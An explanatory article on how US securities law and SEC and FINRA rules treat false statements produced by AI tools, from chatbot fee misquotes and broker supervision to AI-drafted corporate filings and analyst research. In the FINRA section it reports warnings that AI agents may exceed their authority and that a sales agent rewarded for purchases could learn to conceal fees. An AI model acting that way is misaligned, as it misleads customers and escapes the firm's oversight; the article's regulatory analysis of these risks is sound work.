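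These thirteen cases are probably the closest precedent for an adviser who relies on another company's language model. F-Squared had assured the advisers that its record was genuine, whereas AI developers routinely warn users that their models make mistakes, so an adviser who passes on an unchecked answer has less excuse for trusting it. The precedent also covers errors that begin outside the model, such as a wrong fee listed by a data supplier. An assistant that sticks to its sources will repeat the wrong fee, and the adviser will have relayed a false figure much as the thirteen did.

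The SEC orders against the thirteen advisers are a weaker guide to how much checking an adviser must do. Those firms relied on one performance record, which was central to the product and suspiciously good. A busy AI assistant could quote thousands of figures a day, too many for staff to verify individually. Automatically comparing every fee with a reliable database and having staff check a sample of other answers would be a sensible substitute, but the orders don't establish whether it would be enough.

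### AI washing, and the missing chatbot case

Between 2019 and 2023, Delphia claimed that it used machine learning to analyse its clients' own data and choose investments, but it had never built this capability. When SEC examiners raised the problem in 2021, the firm admitted that it had not used the data this way, but it kept making similar claims. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not substantiate the claim. Its client contract also contained an improper hedge clause.

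The cases against both firms drew wide attention because the SEC presented them as its first against AI washing by investment advisers. The firms' penalties totaled $400,000, less than half a per cent of Two Sigma's. The cases show that the Marketing Rule covers statements about AI, but the SEC didn't have to decide how much an adviser must do to prevent a model from inventing facts. The F-Squared and Betterment cases are more useful on that point, even though neither involved generative AI.

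None of the cases in the table, and none of Morrison Foerster's five highlights for October 2026, involved an adviser being punished for a false statement produced by a generative model. Such an order could exist unnoticed, since it might describe the chatbot simply as "software", but advisers have no well-known example to study.

The SEC has recently brought fewer enforcement actions, which could delay a case over AI errors in investment advice, but WilmerHale cautions against treating the decline as a sign of lower risk. The agency's leaders say they don't measure success by the number of cases or the sums collected, and they want staff to open more cases that match their stated priorities.

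### The withdrawn rule on predictive analytics

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on the technology that brokers and advisers use when they interact with investors. The rule would have required firms to identify conflicts of interest in that technology, then eliminate or neutralise the effect of any that put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. It covered any algorithm, model or similar method that predicted or guided investment behaviour, which critics said could include an ordinary spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, together with 13 others, and said it would issue a new one if it decided to return to the subject.

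The proposal, which advisers sometimes mention as the AI rule they almost had, would have done little about factual errors because it targeted conflicts of interest. If a model invents a 0.05% fee because it lacks the right document, no conflict is involved. The proposal would have mattered if an adviser had tuned its assistant to increase sales and the assistant had learned to understate fees, because the error would then systematically benefit the firm. The proposal would also have required firms to test their tools before using them and periodically afterwards. Those tests were meant to reveal conflicts, but they might also have exposed some wrong answers.

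### What examiners look for

Without a specific rule, advisers get most of their hints about AI from the SEC's examination priorities. *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) mentioned supervision of AI in fraud detection, back-office work, anti-money-laundering checks and trading, but not in answering clients' questions. The agency's priorities for automated advice came closer because they covered whether tools worked as firms had told investors, as well as whether the advice fit investors' profiles.

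The SEC's announcement of its fiscal 2027 priorities lists advisers' fiduciary duties and compliance programmes first. It mentions AI lower down, among technologies that may affect market operations, compliance, fraud prevention and investor protection. The SEC also expects compliance programmes to be based on risk and tailored to each business. An adviser who lets an AI assistant talk to clients about fees should therefore have a policy for that use, not just a general AI policy about confidential data and meeting notes.

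A fee examination might find the error sooner than an AI examination would. *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that examiners will review how advisers calculate fees and expenses when they examine conflicts. They will also check whether the costs of a recommended product, including the cost of leaving it, fit the client's profile. An examiner asking why a cost-conscious client bought a 0.50% fund could read the chat in which the assistant quoted its fee as 0.05%.

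Examiners will have their own AI tools. Hunter cites the law firm Proskauer's view that examiners "may simply find more" with these tools, even where the priorities haven't changed. A person can read only a small sample of 100,000 chat transcripts, while software could compare every fee quoted in them with the fund's prospectus. Under the SEC's new examination handbook, however, staff do not consent to other people's AI notetakers in meetings.

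SEC examiners already seem to ask about everyday use of AI. *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that they want to know how firms train and supervise staff on technology and AI. The SEC has also created a post for AI and examinations, and *By creating a new AI and exams position* (Nicodemus, 2026) suggests this may lead to more enforcement of the Marketing Rule.

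Many advisers seem unprepared for SEC examiners' questions about AI tools. *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reports that few firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI. *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask* (Randall, 2026) reports that many adopted tools without first verifying them.

### "Don't wait" for guidance

In October 2026, *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) reported that the director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, which writes policy for advisers and funds, had told advisers not to wait for AI guidance. That advice doesn't protect an adviser who adopts a tool and makes a mistake, because a director's remarks can't waive section 206 or bind the enforcement staff. Advisers who follow it still need to decide what reasonable care requires.

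Earlier speeches by Brian Daly, who has led the division, help explain its approach. In December 2025, Daly favoured targeted action and continued discussion with firms rather than new rules, Proskauer reports. For example, the division issued a staff bulletin on closed-end funds because a rule might not have suited every situation. In January 2026, Daly said that large language models could help advisers decide how to vote clients' shares. But Daly added that models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026).

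Daly addressed the subject again in a February speech to the Investment Company Institute, which represents funds. Daly said that fear of liability was slowing the adoption of AI, but that the difficulties "should not be insurmountable". Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) notes that Daly compared AI with algorithmic and quantitative models, which the industry had learned to manage with standard disclosures and accepted compliance practices. AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma managed such models badly, but the SEC was able to act against both under existing law.

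### Is existing law enough?

Supporters of relying on existing law can point to everything in the table and argue that the SEC needed no special statute for risk models, tax software or a supplier's false track record, and needs none for a chatbot that misquotes a fee. A negligence standard also adapts to technology. Checking thousands of answers against a database has become cheap over the past ten years, so a court can expect more of a careful adviser today without a change in the law. A detailed rule can become outdated more easily. The 2023 proposal, for example, focused on predictive analytics just as firms were becoming interested in language models that write answers.

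The opposing argument is that advisers know their duty but not how to satisfy it. For example, if an adviser's tests show that its assistant misquotes one fee in 200, the settled cases don't establish whether the adviser can launch it with a warning or must take every fee directly from a database. They also don't establish whether a monthly check of 300 answers would be reasonable. Those cases involved concealment, broken promises or almost no checking, while the difficult case is an adviser who tested the tool in good faith and still misinformed someone.

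Daly acknowledged in the February speech that basic questions remain open, including whether an AI tool counts as marketing or investment advice, whether it might require registration, and who is responsible for the information it generates, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026). The last question seems easier than Daly's list suggests when the tool is a registered adviser's own assistant. The adviser owes the duty to its client, and neither Robare's consultants nor F-Squared's assurances removed it. Responsibility is less clear when a client's own AI agent summarises the adviser's documents and gets the fee wrong.

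Record-keeping is a more immediate problem. MFDF's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* (2026) reports Daly as saying that the SEC has not clarified which electronic communications fall under its record-keeping rule for advisers. An adviser who is unsure whether to keep the assistant's transcripts would be wise to do so. By late 2024, the SEC had collected more than $2 billion in penalties from financial firms that failed to preserve staff messages. But keeping the transcripts also gives examiners, and anyone who sues, a searchable record of the firm's mistakes.

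The SEC can take a very long time to settle such questions. Cadwalader's *Regulatory Developments in Digital Finance, February 2026* (2026) describes how Daly quoted a 2005 speech in which the agency's general counsel asked whether posting a document online counts as delivering it. Daly still considered the question relevant more than twenty years later. AI tools change much faster, and commercial suppliers are already offering guidance. Randall describes a list by DeepVest of nine questions for advisers to ask AI vendors, though DeepVest has its own interest in how advisers choose AI products.

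Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC for its view of investment advice from AI agents. Daly asked the industry for ideas in February, and *SEC And AI* (Alois, 2026) reported that the SEC had scheduled a November roundtable on market participants' use of AI and its risks. The Commission has had only two members, both Republicans, since Hester Peirce resigned in October 2026.

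The critics are right about the uncertainty, but that doesn't mean the SEC needs a new rule. In February 2017, its staff published guidance for robo-advisers that covered disclosures, client questionnaires and compliance programmes, including testing an algorithm before launch and monitoring it afterwards. In similar guidance on language models, the staff could work through a few examples, such as an assistant that misquotes one fee in 200, and explain what checks they would consider reasonable. The guidance would not bind a court, but a small adviser would learn much more from it than from being told "don't wait".

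## Supervision of AI at broker-dealers

If a broker-dealer's assistant states the false 0.05% fee, FINRA's rules apply. They regulate individual messages in more detail than the Advisers Act does, and specify who must approve a message and what records the firm must keep. FINRA designed many of these rules for advertisements, letters and emails, which a supervisor can read before the firm sends them.

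### A wrong fee under Rule 2210

The main rule, FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, has two bans on false statements. One covers any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading statement or claim" and doesn't mention fault or materiality. The other covers distributing a communication that the firm "knows or has reason to know" contains an untrue statement of material fact. A careful firm whose AI assistant made one mistake could argue that the second ban would be pointless if the first covered every innocent error. FINRA could reply that the first ban has no exception for them. The dispute matters less if customers had already complained that the assistant misstated fees, because the firm then had reason to know about the errors.

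FINRA lets firms put further explanation behind a link, but firms can't use a link to correct a message that is false on its face. Adding a link to the prospectus below an AI tool's false answer would therefore not correct it.

Quoting a real figure can also break the rule. Suppose the fund's manager is temporarily waiving most of its fee, so that investors pay 0.05% instead of the usual 0.50%. An assistant that quotes the fund's past returns must also give the 0.50% figure. It may include the 0.05% figure only if it presents both fairly and explains whether the waiver is voluntary or contractual and how long it lasts. A model that copied the lower figure from a real fact sheet could easily omit the higher one and the explanation of the waiver.

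Rule 2210 also bans most projections of performance. An assistant that tells the public a fund "will return 7% a year" breaks the rule even if the fund later earns 7%. In October 2026 the SEC approved a new exception for projections and target returns, but it generally excludes messages to a mass audience (Almazora, 2026, *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*). Firms that use the exception must keep records showing where each projection came from, which would be difficult if a language model had made the projection up.

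### How to classify a chat answer

FINRA Rule 2210 sorts written messages by audience. The category determines whether a registered principal, a supervisor who has passed a FINRA qualification exam, must approve the message before the firm uses it.

| Category | Audience | Principal's approval before use |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Up to 25 retail investors within 30 days | Not required |
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | Required, with exceptions |
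| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | Not required if the firm has suitable review procedures |

In May 2024 FINRA added two answers about AI to its frequently asked questions on Rule 2210. In one, it confirmed that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI tool writes them. In the other, it explained that chatbot messages can fall into any of the rule's three categories of communication, depending on their nature and how many people receive them.

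The second answer doesn't explain how to count recipients. Suppose 40 customers ask about the fund in one month, and the assistant gives each of them the wrong fee in slightly different words. The answers are correspondence if they count as 40 private conversations. If they count as one statement to 40 people, a principal should have approved it before the first customer saw it, when the firm couldn't yet know how many others would ask.

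The definition of a retail communication also covers messages that a firm makes available to more than 25 people, so a stored reply on a public website about account charges seems to qualify. An answer written for one customer about their own account looks more like correspondence, and the fund-fee answer falls between the two.

A retail communication doesn't need a principal's prior approval if it makes no recommendation and doesn't promote the firm's products or services. FINRA gives the example of a message that only explains facts about an individual retirement account. This exemption works well for a leaflet, which a firm writes once, but an AI assistant could invent a rule about retirement-account withdrawals and repeat it to thousands of customers without a principal having approved the answer. The ban on false statements would still apply, and the firm would still have to supervise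 the answers as it does correspondence. Chatbots in Saturn's UK test invented rules and made mistakes about pension tax, so factual answers may need as much checking as promotional ones.

### Approving answers that do not exist yet

A principal can't approve an answer before the assistant has written it, and holding each answer for review would defeat the purpose of a live chat. If an assistant gave 5,000 promotional answers a day and each took two minutes to review, the firm would need about 21 principals reviewing answers for eight hours a day.

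One solution is to have a principal approve a template, such as "This fund charges X% a year", and let software insert the number from a checked database. FINRA's filing rules already allow something similar. Firms must normally send FINRA any retail communication that promotes a specific mutual fund within ten business days of first use, but they don't have to refile a template when only the statistics change. A template is less useful when a customer asks a follow-up question nobody anticipated.

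Approval by a person doesn't catch everything. Before a firm filed a communication that compared or ranked funds using the firm's own measures, a principal had to approve it. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) reports that about 13% of such communications filed between 2023 and 2025 still did not comply with the rules, a rate FINRA considers relatively low.

In the same notice, published in July 2026, FINRA proposed to drop the general requirement for prior approval and have each firm decide, in written procedures, which retail communications a principal must approve beforehand. Firms would have to train staff, monitor the messages they didn't review in advance and keep evidence that they had done so. FINRA listed eight factors for firms to consider, including the product's complexity, the preparer's qualifications and any past problems with similar messages. For AI-written messages,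 firms could also consider the qualifications of the people who validate or review the tool. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026) describes the proposal as one of the most significant efforts of its kind in over a decade.

Under the proposal, a firm might require prior approval for any comparison of two funds but let its AI assistant state a single fee taken directly from a database without approval. A wrong fee would still violate the ban on false statements, which FINRA does not propose to change. The risk is that firms will label a message "low risk" because reviewing it is expensive. Comments closed on September 11, and the SEC would have to approve the change before it takes effect.

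### The supervisory system

FINRA Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed for its business. If an AI assistant misstates one fee, that doesn't prove the system was unreasonable, but a firm that never tested the assistant could violate the rule even if every answer was correct. Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* reports that FINRA applies its rules to tools a firm buys as well as those it builds, so a broker can't leave supervision of a purchased tool to its supplier.

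The firm's procedures must cover incoming messages as well as outgoing ones. If a customer types, "You told me 0.05%, but I'm paying 0.50%," the firm needs a way to recognise this as a complaint and handle it properly. An assistant that apologises, gives the correct fee and closes the chat may satisfy the customer, but the firm could miss a warning that hundreds of other people received the same wrong answer.

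Many errors may reach customers through employees instead of a public chatbot. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA noted that brokers mainly used generative AI to make internal work more efficient, most commonly by summarising documents and extracting information from them. If an internal tool misreads a prospectus and a salesperson emails the wrong fee to a client, the email is ordinary correspondence under Rule 2210, and a reviewer may not know that the fee came from a language model.

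Firms can also use AI to check AI. FINRA accepts AI tools as part of a reasonable supervisory system if firms vet, test and monitor them. If an assistant got 1,000 of its 100,000 monthly answers wrong and a second model caught 90% of the errors, customers would still receive 100 wrong answers a month. Many more errors would reach customers if both models relied on the same outdated prospectus, because the checker would approve any outdated fee the assistant quoted from it. A firm should therefore plant errors and measure how often the checker misses them.

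### Which records to keep

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep communications relating to their business for at least three years. The requirement covers both the customer's question and the AI assistant's answer in a chat. For a retail communication, the firm must also record when it first and last used the message and which principal approved it. If no principal approved it, the record must name the person who prepared or distributed the message. A language model isn't a person, so the firm presumably has to name an employee responsible for the tool.

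The rules are less clear about material customers never see, such as the firm's standing instructions to the model, the documents it retrieved and any drafts it discarded. Without this material, the firm may be unable to tell whether the 0.05% came from an old prospectus or had no source. FINRA suggested in its 2026 report that firms store logs of prompts and outputs, and track which version of a model they used and when. If a supplier changed the model on March 3 and the errors began that afternoon, the firm could use a version log to identify which answers to recheck.

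A securities industry group told the SEC that the current recordkeeping requirements are outdated and too broad, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* (2025). Narrower rules would reduce costs, but they could also make it harder to reconstruct an AI error that a customer discovers two years later.

### When an answer becomes a recommendation

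The SEC's Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker recommends a securities transaction or an investment strategy to a retail customer. FINRA's chatbot guidance notes that this includes recommendations made with AI. The broker must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation, whereas an investment adviser's fiduciary duty covers the whole advisory relationship.

"This fund charges 0.05% a year" is a statement of fact, while "At 0.05%, this fund would suit your retirement account better than the one you own" is almost certainly a recommendation. For messages that fall between these, the SEC looks at the circumstances, including whether the customer could reasonably see the message as a call to action and how closely it fits that customer's situation. An assistant connected to account records can tailor its answers, so they can become recommendations more easily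 than a general chatbot's.

A wrong fee is more serious when the assistant has made a recommendation. Regulation Best Interest requires reasonable diligence, care and skill in understanding the costs of a recommended investment, and the SEC doesn't have to prove scienter. A broker that let its assistant compare funds without access to their actual fees would struggle to show that it had understood those costs. Restricting the assistant to facts reduces this risk, but an instruction such as "do not give recommendations" isn't enough. The firm has to test whether the assistant still makes them when customers ask which investment to buy.

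### FINRA's guidance on AI

In Regulatory Notice 24-09, issued in June 2024, FINRA mostly reminded firms that existing rules apply to generative AI. It gave more practical suggestions in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, which was the first to have a separate section on the subject. FINRA suggested that firms test models for accuracy, reliability, integrity and privacy before use. After launch, firms could monitor prompts and answers, have people review outputs and check regularly for errors and bias.

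The 2026 report also discussed AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks as well as answer questions. FINRA warned that agents might exceed their authority, lack specialist knowledge or take a series of steps that is hard to trace. It also warned about badly designed rewards. For example, a sales agent rewarded during training for each completed purchase could learn not to mention fees that put customers off.

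FINRA published its 2027 report on December 7, 2026. Almazora reports that FINRA warned of AI agents drifting beyond their intended scope and compounding hallucinated errors. In the 2026 report, FINRA had mainly asked firms to consider where to place human oversight and how to restrict an agent's actions. The 2027 report suggested specific safeguards, such as detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts.

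Law firms differ in how strongly they describe these reports. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) says FINRA expects firms to update their written procedures where necessary as their use of technology changes. This is consistent with the report being nonbinding, because Rule 3110 already requires procedures that fit the business. Goodwin (2026) treats the annual report as a signal of where FINRA will focus its resources in its next round of examinations.

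An examiner who finds no output logs can ask how else the broker would discover that its AI assistant had been misquoting a fee. A small firm might give a good answer if it reads 200 chats a week and compares the fees with the prospectuses, but pointing to a lack of complaints probably isn't enough. Following every suggestion does not protect a firm that sends out a false answer, because the ban in Rule 2210 still applies.

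### Cases about automated and unsupervised messages

FINRA's 2021 settlement with the online broker Robinhood shows how it has treated false information from ordinary software. FINRA found that Robinhood had negligently given customers false or misleading information, including about how much cash they had, how much they could spend and whether they faced margin calls, which are demands for more money to support borrowing. Some customers saw incorrect negative cash balances. FINRA attributed more than $7 million in customer losses to the firm's misstatements.

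Robinhood also used bots to approve customers for options trading, with limited oversight by principals. The bots approved thousands of people who did not meet the firm's criteria or whose applications contained warning signs. Robinhood paid a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in restitution. The fine also covered system outages and other failures, so it doesn't show how much FINRA would fine a firm for false account information alone.

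FINRA's 2024 case against M1 Finance involved social media influencers the firm had paid to promote it. The firm did not review or approve their posts before use or keep copies, and some of the posts were misleading. M1 Finance paid $850,000. FINRA's guidance section *Communications with the Public* still lists inadequate supervision of influencers and missing records among the regulator's findings. A broker with an unmonitored chatbot has much the same problem but less excuse, because it can restrict a chatbot's topics and documents more tightly than it can control an influencer.

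Neither case involved a language model. The Robinhood settlement is the closer precedent for a wrong fee because Robinhood's software gave customers false information about their own accounts.

### Trading agents on retail platforms

An AI agent with access to a brokerage account can make a trade based on a false fact. Suppose an agent misreads a fund's 0.50% fee as 0.05%, decides that the fund is cheaper than the customer's current one, and switches $100,000 into it. If the old holding had a $30,000 taxable gain and the customer pays 15% on such gains, the customer will owe $4,500 in tax on the sale. That is ten times the $450 by which the agent understated the new fund's annual cost.

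In a letter dated June 23, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats questioned the SEC about brokers that let customers connect AI agents to their accounts. *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* (Miczulski) reports that Robinhood had begun allowing this less than a month earlier. The lawmakers noted that brokers said in their disclosures that they did not supervise these agents or guarantee their accuracy. Their 13 questions included what liability AI developers bear, whether a customer's choice of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties, and when an agent or its developer must register with the SEC. They also asked whether the agency had assessed the risk of agents acting on hallucinated or outdated information.

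If a broker's data feed gives a customer's AI agent an incorrect fee of 0.05% for a fund, the broker has made the false statement and FINRA Rule 2210 should apply. If the agent misreads a correct prospectus, the error isn't obviously the broker's communication or recommendation. The agent's developer may be outside FINRA's reach, since FINRA regulates only its member firms and their staff.

The case is harder when the broker advertises an agent or helps configure it. Under FINRA's social media guidance, a third party's post can become the firm's own communication if the firm helped prepare it or endorsed it. FINRA could apply the same reasoning to an agent's answers. A disclaimer might help show that the broker had no part in the answers, but it wouldn't remove the broker's existing duties. Section 29(a) of the Exchange Act voids contract terms that waive compliance with the Act or with FINRA's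 rules.

The lawmakers asked for a reply by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public response by August 13. Brokers can adopt some of the safeguards raised in the letter without an answer about liability, such as order-size limits, transaction logs and trade-approval procedures. If the broker's confirmation screen showed the fund's actual 0.50% fee and the expected tax on the sale, the customer could stop the agent's mistake before it cost anything.

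## Errors in company disclosures and analyst research

Some listed companies now use language models to draft parts of their reports to investors. The chief financial officer of the chipmaker ON Semiconductor has described using generative AI for large parts of its financial reports, according to the law firm KJK (2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise is piloting its own model to write first drafts of the financial statements in its SEC filings.

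Suppose a manufacturer uses such a tool for its quarterly report. Its backlog of undelivered orders has fallen from $500 million to $480 million over the year, but the tool writes $840 million, and the company files the report without noticing the error. Investors read that the backlog grew by 68%, when it actually shrank by 4%. Three weeks later the company corrects the figure, and its share price falls from $20 to $17.

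### The elements of securities fraud

Rule 10b-5 bans untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. The backlog figure is untrue, and because it describes the present, the company can't use the protection that Congress gave to forecasts.

It doesn't matter here that software wrote the number. SEC chair Paul Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, called the agency's mandate to protect investors "technology neutral". The law firm Gunderson Dettmer notes that he restated the usual test of materiality for disclosures about AI. The error is very probably material under that test. In 1999 guidance, SEC staff rejected a mechanical 5% cutoff and told companies to consider whether a misstatement hides a change in a trend, as this one does.

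A defendant must also have "made" the statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the maker is whoever has ultimate authority over a statement's content and over whether and how to communicate it. The Court compared the maker to a person who delivers a speech that a speechwriter drafted. The AI tool and its developer are in the speechwriter's position. The manufacturer made the statement, and the officers who signed the report probably did too.

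People who didn't make a false statement can still be liable for spreading it. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed investors false claims that his boss had supplied. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Supreme Court held that knowingly passing on a falsehood can violate the parts of Rule 10b-5 that cover fraudulent schemes. An investor relations employee who knew the true backlog but emailed the AI's figure to shareholders could be liable in the same way. The decision wouldn't support a claim if everyone involved believed the figure.

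Private investors, unlike the SEC, must also prove reliance and loss. Few could show that they had read the backlog figure, but *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) lets courts presume reliance when shares trade in an efficient market, because the price reflects public information. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the error did not affect the price. Under *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), investors must also prove that the error caused their loss. Someone who bought 1,000 shares at $20 lost $3,000 when the price fell to $17, but if the company announced a factory closure the same day, that investor must show how much of the loss came from the error rather than the closure.

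### Scienter when a machine wrote the number

Cal Corporate Law's *Can AI Act With Scienter?* examines whether a tool that drafts a false disclosure could have the state of mind that the Supreme Court required in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). Courts can probably avoid the question by looking at what people at the company knew, but perhaps nobody there had the wrong number in mind. Investors could ask what an employee who typed $840 million knew, but an employee who only told the tool to produce a draft may have known nothing about the backlog.

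Appeals courts differ on whose knowledge counts. The Fifth Circuit looks at the officials who made or approved a statement or supplied information for it. The Second Circuit has accepted that investors might sometimes show a company's scienter without naming a guilty individual. Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit wrote in 2008 that if General Motors announced sales of a million SUVs and had sold none, someone senior enough to approve the announcement must have known it was false. The backlog error is less extreme, but if the manufacturer's chief executive had told the board a week earlier that orders were falling, he or she would find it hard to explain signing a report that showed 68% growth.

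The evidence would be stronger if the company had ignored a warning, such as an email from a sales manager telling the finance department that $840 million couldn't be right. A known error rate might also be enough. If the company's own tests showed that the tool got one figure in 50 wrong, a 400-figure report would contain about eight errors on average, and filing it unchecked would look severely reckless. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the report would have only about a 4% chance of containing any error, and skipping the check would look more like ordinary carelessness.

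This gives companies a reason not to measure the error rate. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as recklessness, but investors would find recklessness harder to prove without test results.

Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a complaint by investors must also set out facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court required this inference to be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation, and a software error that nobody noticed is a good innocent explanation. Investors usually can't demand the company's internal documents until the judge has decided that the complaint is strong enough, so they may need a former employee to tell them about test results and drafts that might show recklessness.

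The SEC can subpoena such records before it sues. Haynes Boone's *SEC Enforcement Highlights from Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that since March 2025 the commissioners, rather than the enforcement director, have decided whether to give staff this power. The law firm expects the agency to emphasise intentional fraud and measurable investor harm.

### Provisions that do not require intent

Several other provisions could cover the backlog error even if nobody at the company had scienter.

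| Provision | Who can sue | Fault needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | SEC and investors | Scienter | Investors must prove reliance and loss |
| Securities Act section 17(a)(2) and (3) | SEC (most courts bar private suits) | Negligence | Covers only offers and sales of securities |
| Securities Act section 11 | Investors | None for the company; others can show due diligence | Covers only registered offerings |
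| Exchange Act section 13(a) | SEC | None | Covers only the reports that companies must file |

In *Aaron v. SEC*, the Supreme Court required scienter under section 17(a)(1), which covers schemes to defraud, but not under the other two subsections. Subsection (2) covers obtaining money or property through an untrue statement, so it applies if the manufacturer sold shares before correcting the backlog figure. Subsection (3) covers practices that operate as a fraud on buyers, regardless of intent. It might apply to a company that regularly sold shares while publishing unchecked AI figures each quarter.

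The SEC still settles cases on negligence. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) describes a broker-dealer that advertised options data delivered "in fractions of seconds" when delays averaged about 23 seconds. The SEC said the firm knew about the delays, but the settlement included only a negligence-based violation, with a $5 million penalty.

Section 11 is stricter because it makes the company liable even for innocent errors. It applies to the registration statement, which a company files to sell securities to the public and which often incorporates its recent quarterly reports. Suppose the manufacturer had sold 10 million new shares at $20 with the false backlog in its registration statement. Buyers who still held those shares at $17 could claim up to $30 million, minus any part of the loss that the company could prove had another cause.

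Directors, underwriters and officers who signed the registration statement can escape liability by proving due diligence, meaning that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court rejected this defence from people who had accepted management's word without checking documents they could easily have obtained. Relying on an AI tool's output without checking it seems no better. The standard is lower for sections prepared by an expert, such as audited accounts. An AI model doesn't qualify as an expert, because an expert must be a person whose profession lends authority to the statement and who consents in writing.

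Investors can sue under Section 11 only if they can trace their shares to the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). If 10 million new shares mix with 100 million old ones, someone who later buys on the open market usually can't show which kind they bought. Kasner, Musoff and colleagues include tracing among the issues they are following in *AI-Related Claims and Other Securities Litigation Trends to Watch* (2026).

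### Opinions nobody held

An AI tool can also draft a company's opinions. *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) involved a pharmacy services company that said it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. The speaker can still be liable for an opinion that it doesn't hold, that includes a false fact, or that misleads investors about its basis. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

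If a company writes "We believe our $840 million backlog will support growth next year" and the backlog figure is wrong, the word "believe" doesn't protect the company. If an AI tool writes "We believe our reserve for warranty claims is adequate" because such reports usually contain that sentence, and no officer ever considered the reserve, the company may be claiming a belief that nobody holds. Even if an officer read the sentence and agreed with it, investors would expect somebody to have looked at the warranty claims first. *Omnicare* was a section 11 case, but many courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

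### Certifications and disclosure controls

The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that, based on their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no untrue statement of material fact. An officer who honestly believed an incorrect backlog figure therefore hasn't certified falsely on that point. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls, the procedures for gathering and checking what it must report. An officer who doesn't know that an AI tool supplies some of the figures is unlikely to have evaluated how the company checks them. Knowingly certifying a noncompliant report is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, or twenty if willful.

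The SEC can also act against the company for poor disclosure controls. In 2021, First American Financial paid $487,616 after its executives issued public statements about a data leak without knowing that the company's security staff had found the flaw months earlier. A manufacturer would have the same weakness if its data scientists knew that the AI tool misread tables but nobody told the people preparing the quarterly report.

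A single wrong number doesn't prove that a company's disclosure controls were bad. In the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company hit by a major cyberattack, a judge rejected the disclosure controls claim in July 2024, reasoning that errors can happen without a systemic deficiency. Gibson Dunn notes that the SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

Since 2023, US exchanges have required listed companies to recover incentive pay that executives earned on figures the company later had to restate, even if nobody was at fault. An AI error in reported revenue could trigger this requirement. Correcting the backlog alone wouldn't, because it usually falls outside the financial statements.

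Chinese exchanges can punish careless filings more directly. 文 (2026), in *年报出现34处错误，000926，被交易所通报批评！*, reports that the Shenzhen exchange publicly censured the property developer Hubei Fuxing and four of its officers over 34 errors in an annual report. One error gave the price of a plot of land as 1.99 billion yuan instead of 199 million. In another, the company marked the section on qualified audit opinions "not applicable" although its auditor had issued one. The exchange faulted the officers for a lack of diligence, not an intent to deceive. 文 doesn't mention AI, but an exchange could apply the same standard to errors that an AI tool introduced.

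### Analysts who sign AI-drafted research

The SEC adopted Regulation Analyst Certification in 2003, after brokers' research analysts had promoted shares they privately disparaged. It requires each research report to include the analyst's certification that the report accurately reflects their personal views. The regulation defines an analyst as a natural person, so an AI model can't sign. If a model recommends buying the manufacturer's shares and the analyst signs after only glancing at the argument, the certification is doubtful. An analyst who checks the argument and agrees with it can sign honestly, because people can adopt views that someone else wrote.

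The certification covers views rather than facts, and an analyst can sincerely hold a view that depends on a wrong number. FINRA Rule 2241 partly fills this gap by requiring brokers to have procedures reasonably designed to ensure that purported facts in research are based on reliable information and that recommendations and price targets have a reasonable basis. If the manufacturer itself filed the $840 million figure, an analyst who used it probably had a reasonable basis. If the filing was correct and the analyst's AI tool misread it, relying on the tool without opening the filing would be hard to defend.

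Rule 2241 now matters more to the largest brokers. Gibson Dunn reports that in December 2025 the SEC agreed, subject to court approval, to ease the remaining restrictions of an early-2000s settlement that separated research from investment banking. The brokers had argued that the rule already dealt with the conflicts of interest the settlement targeted.

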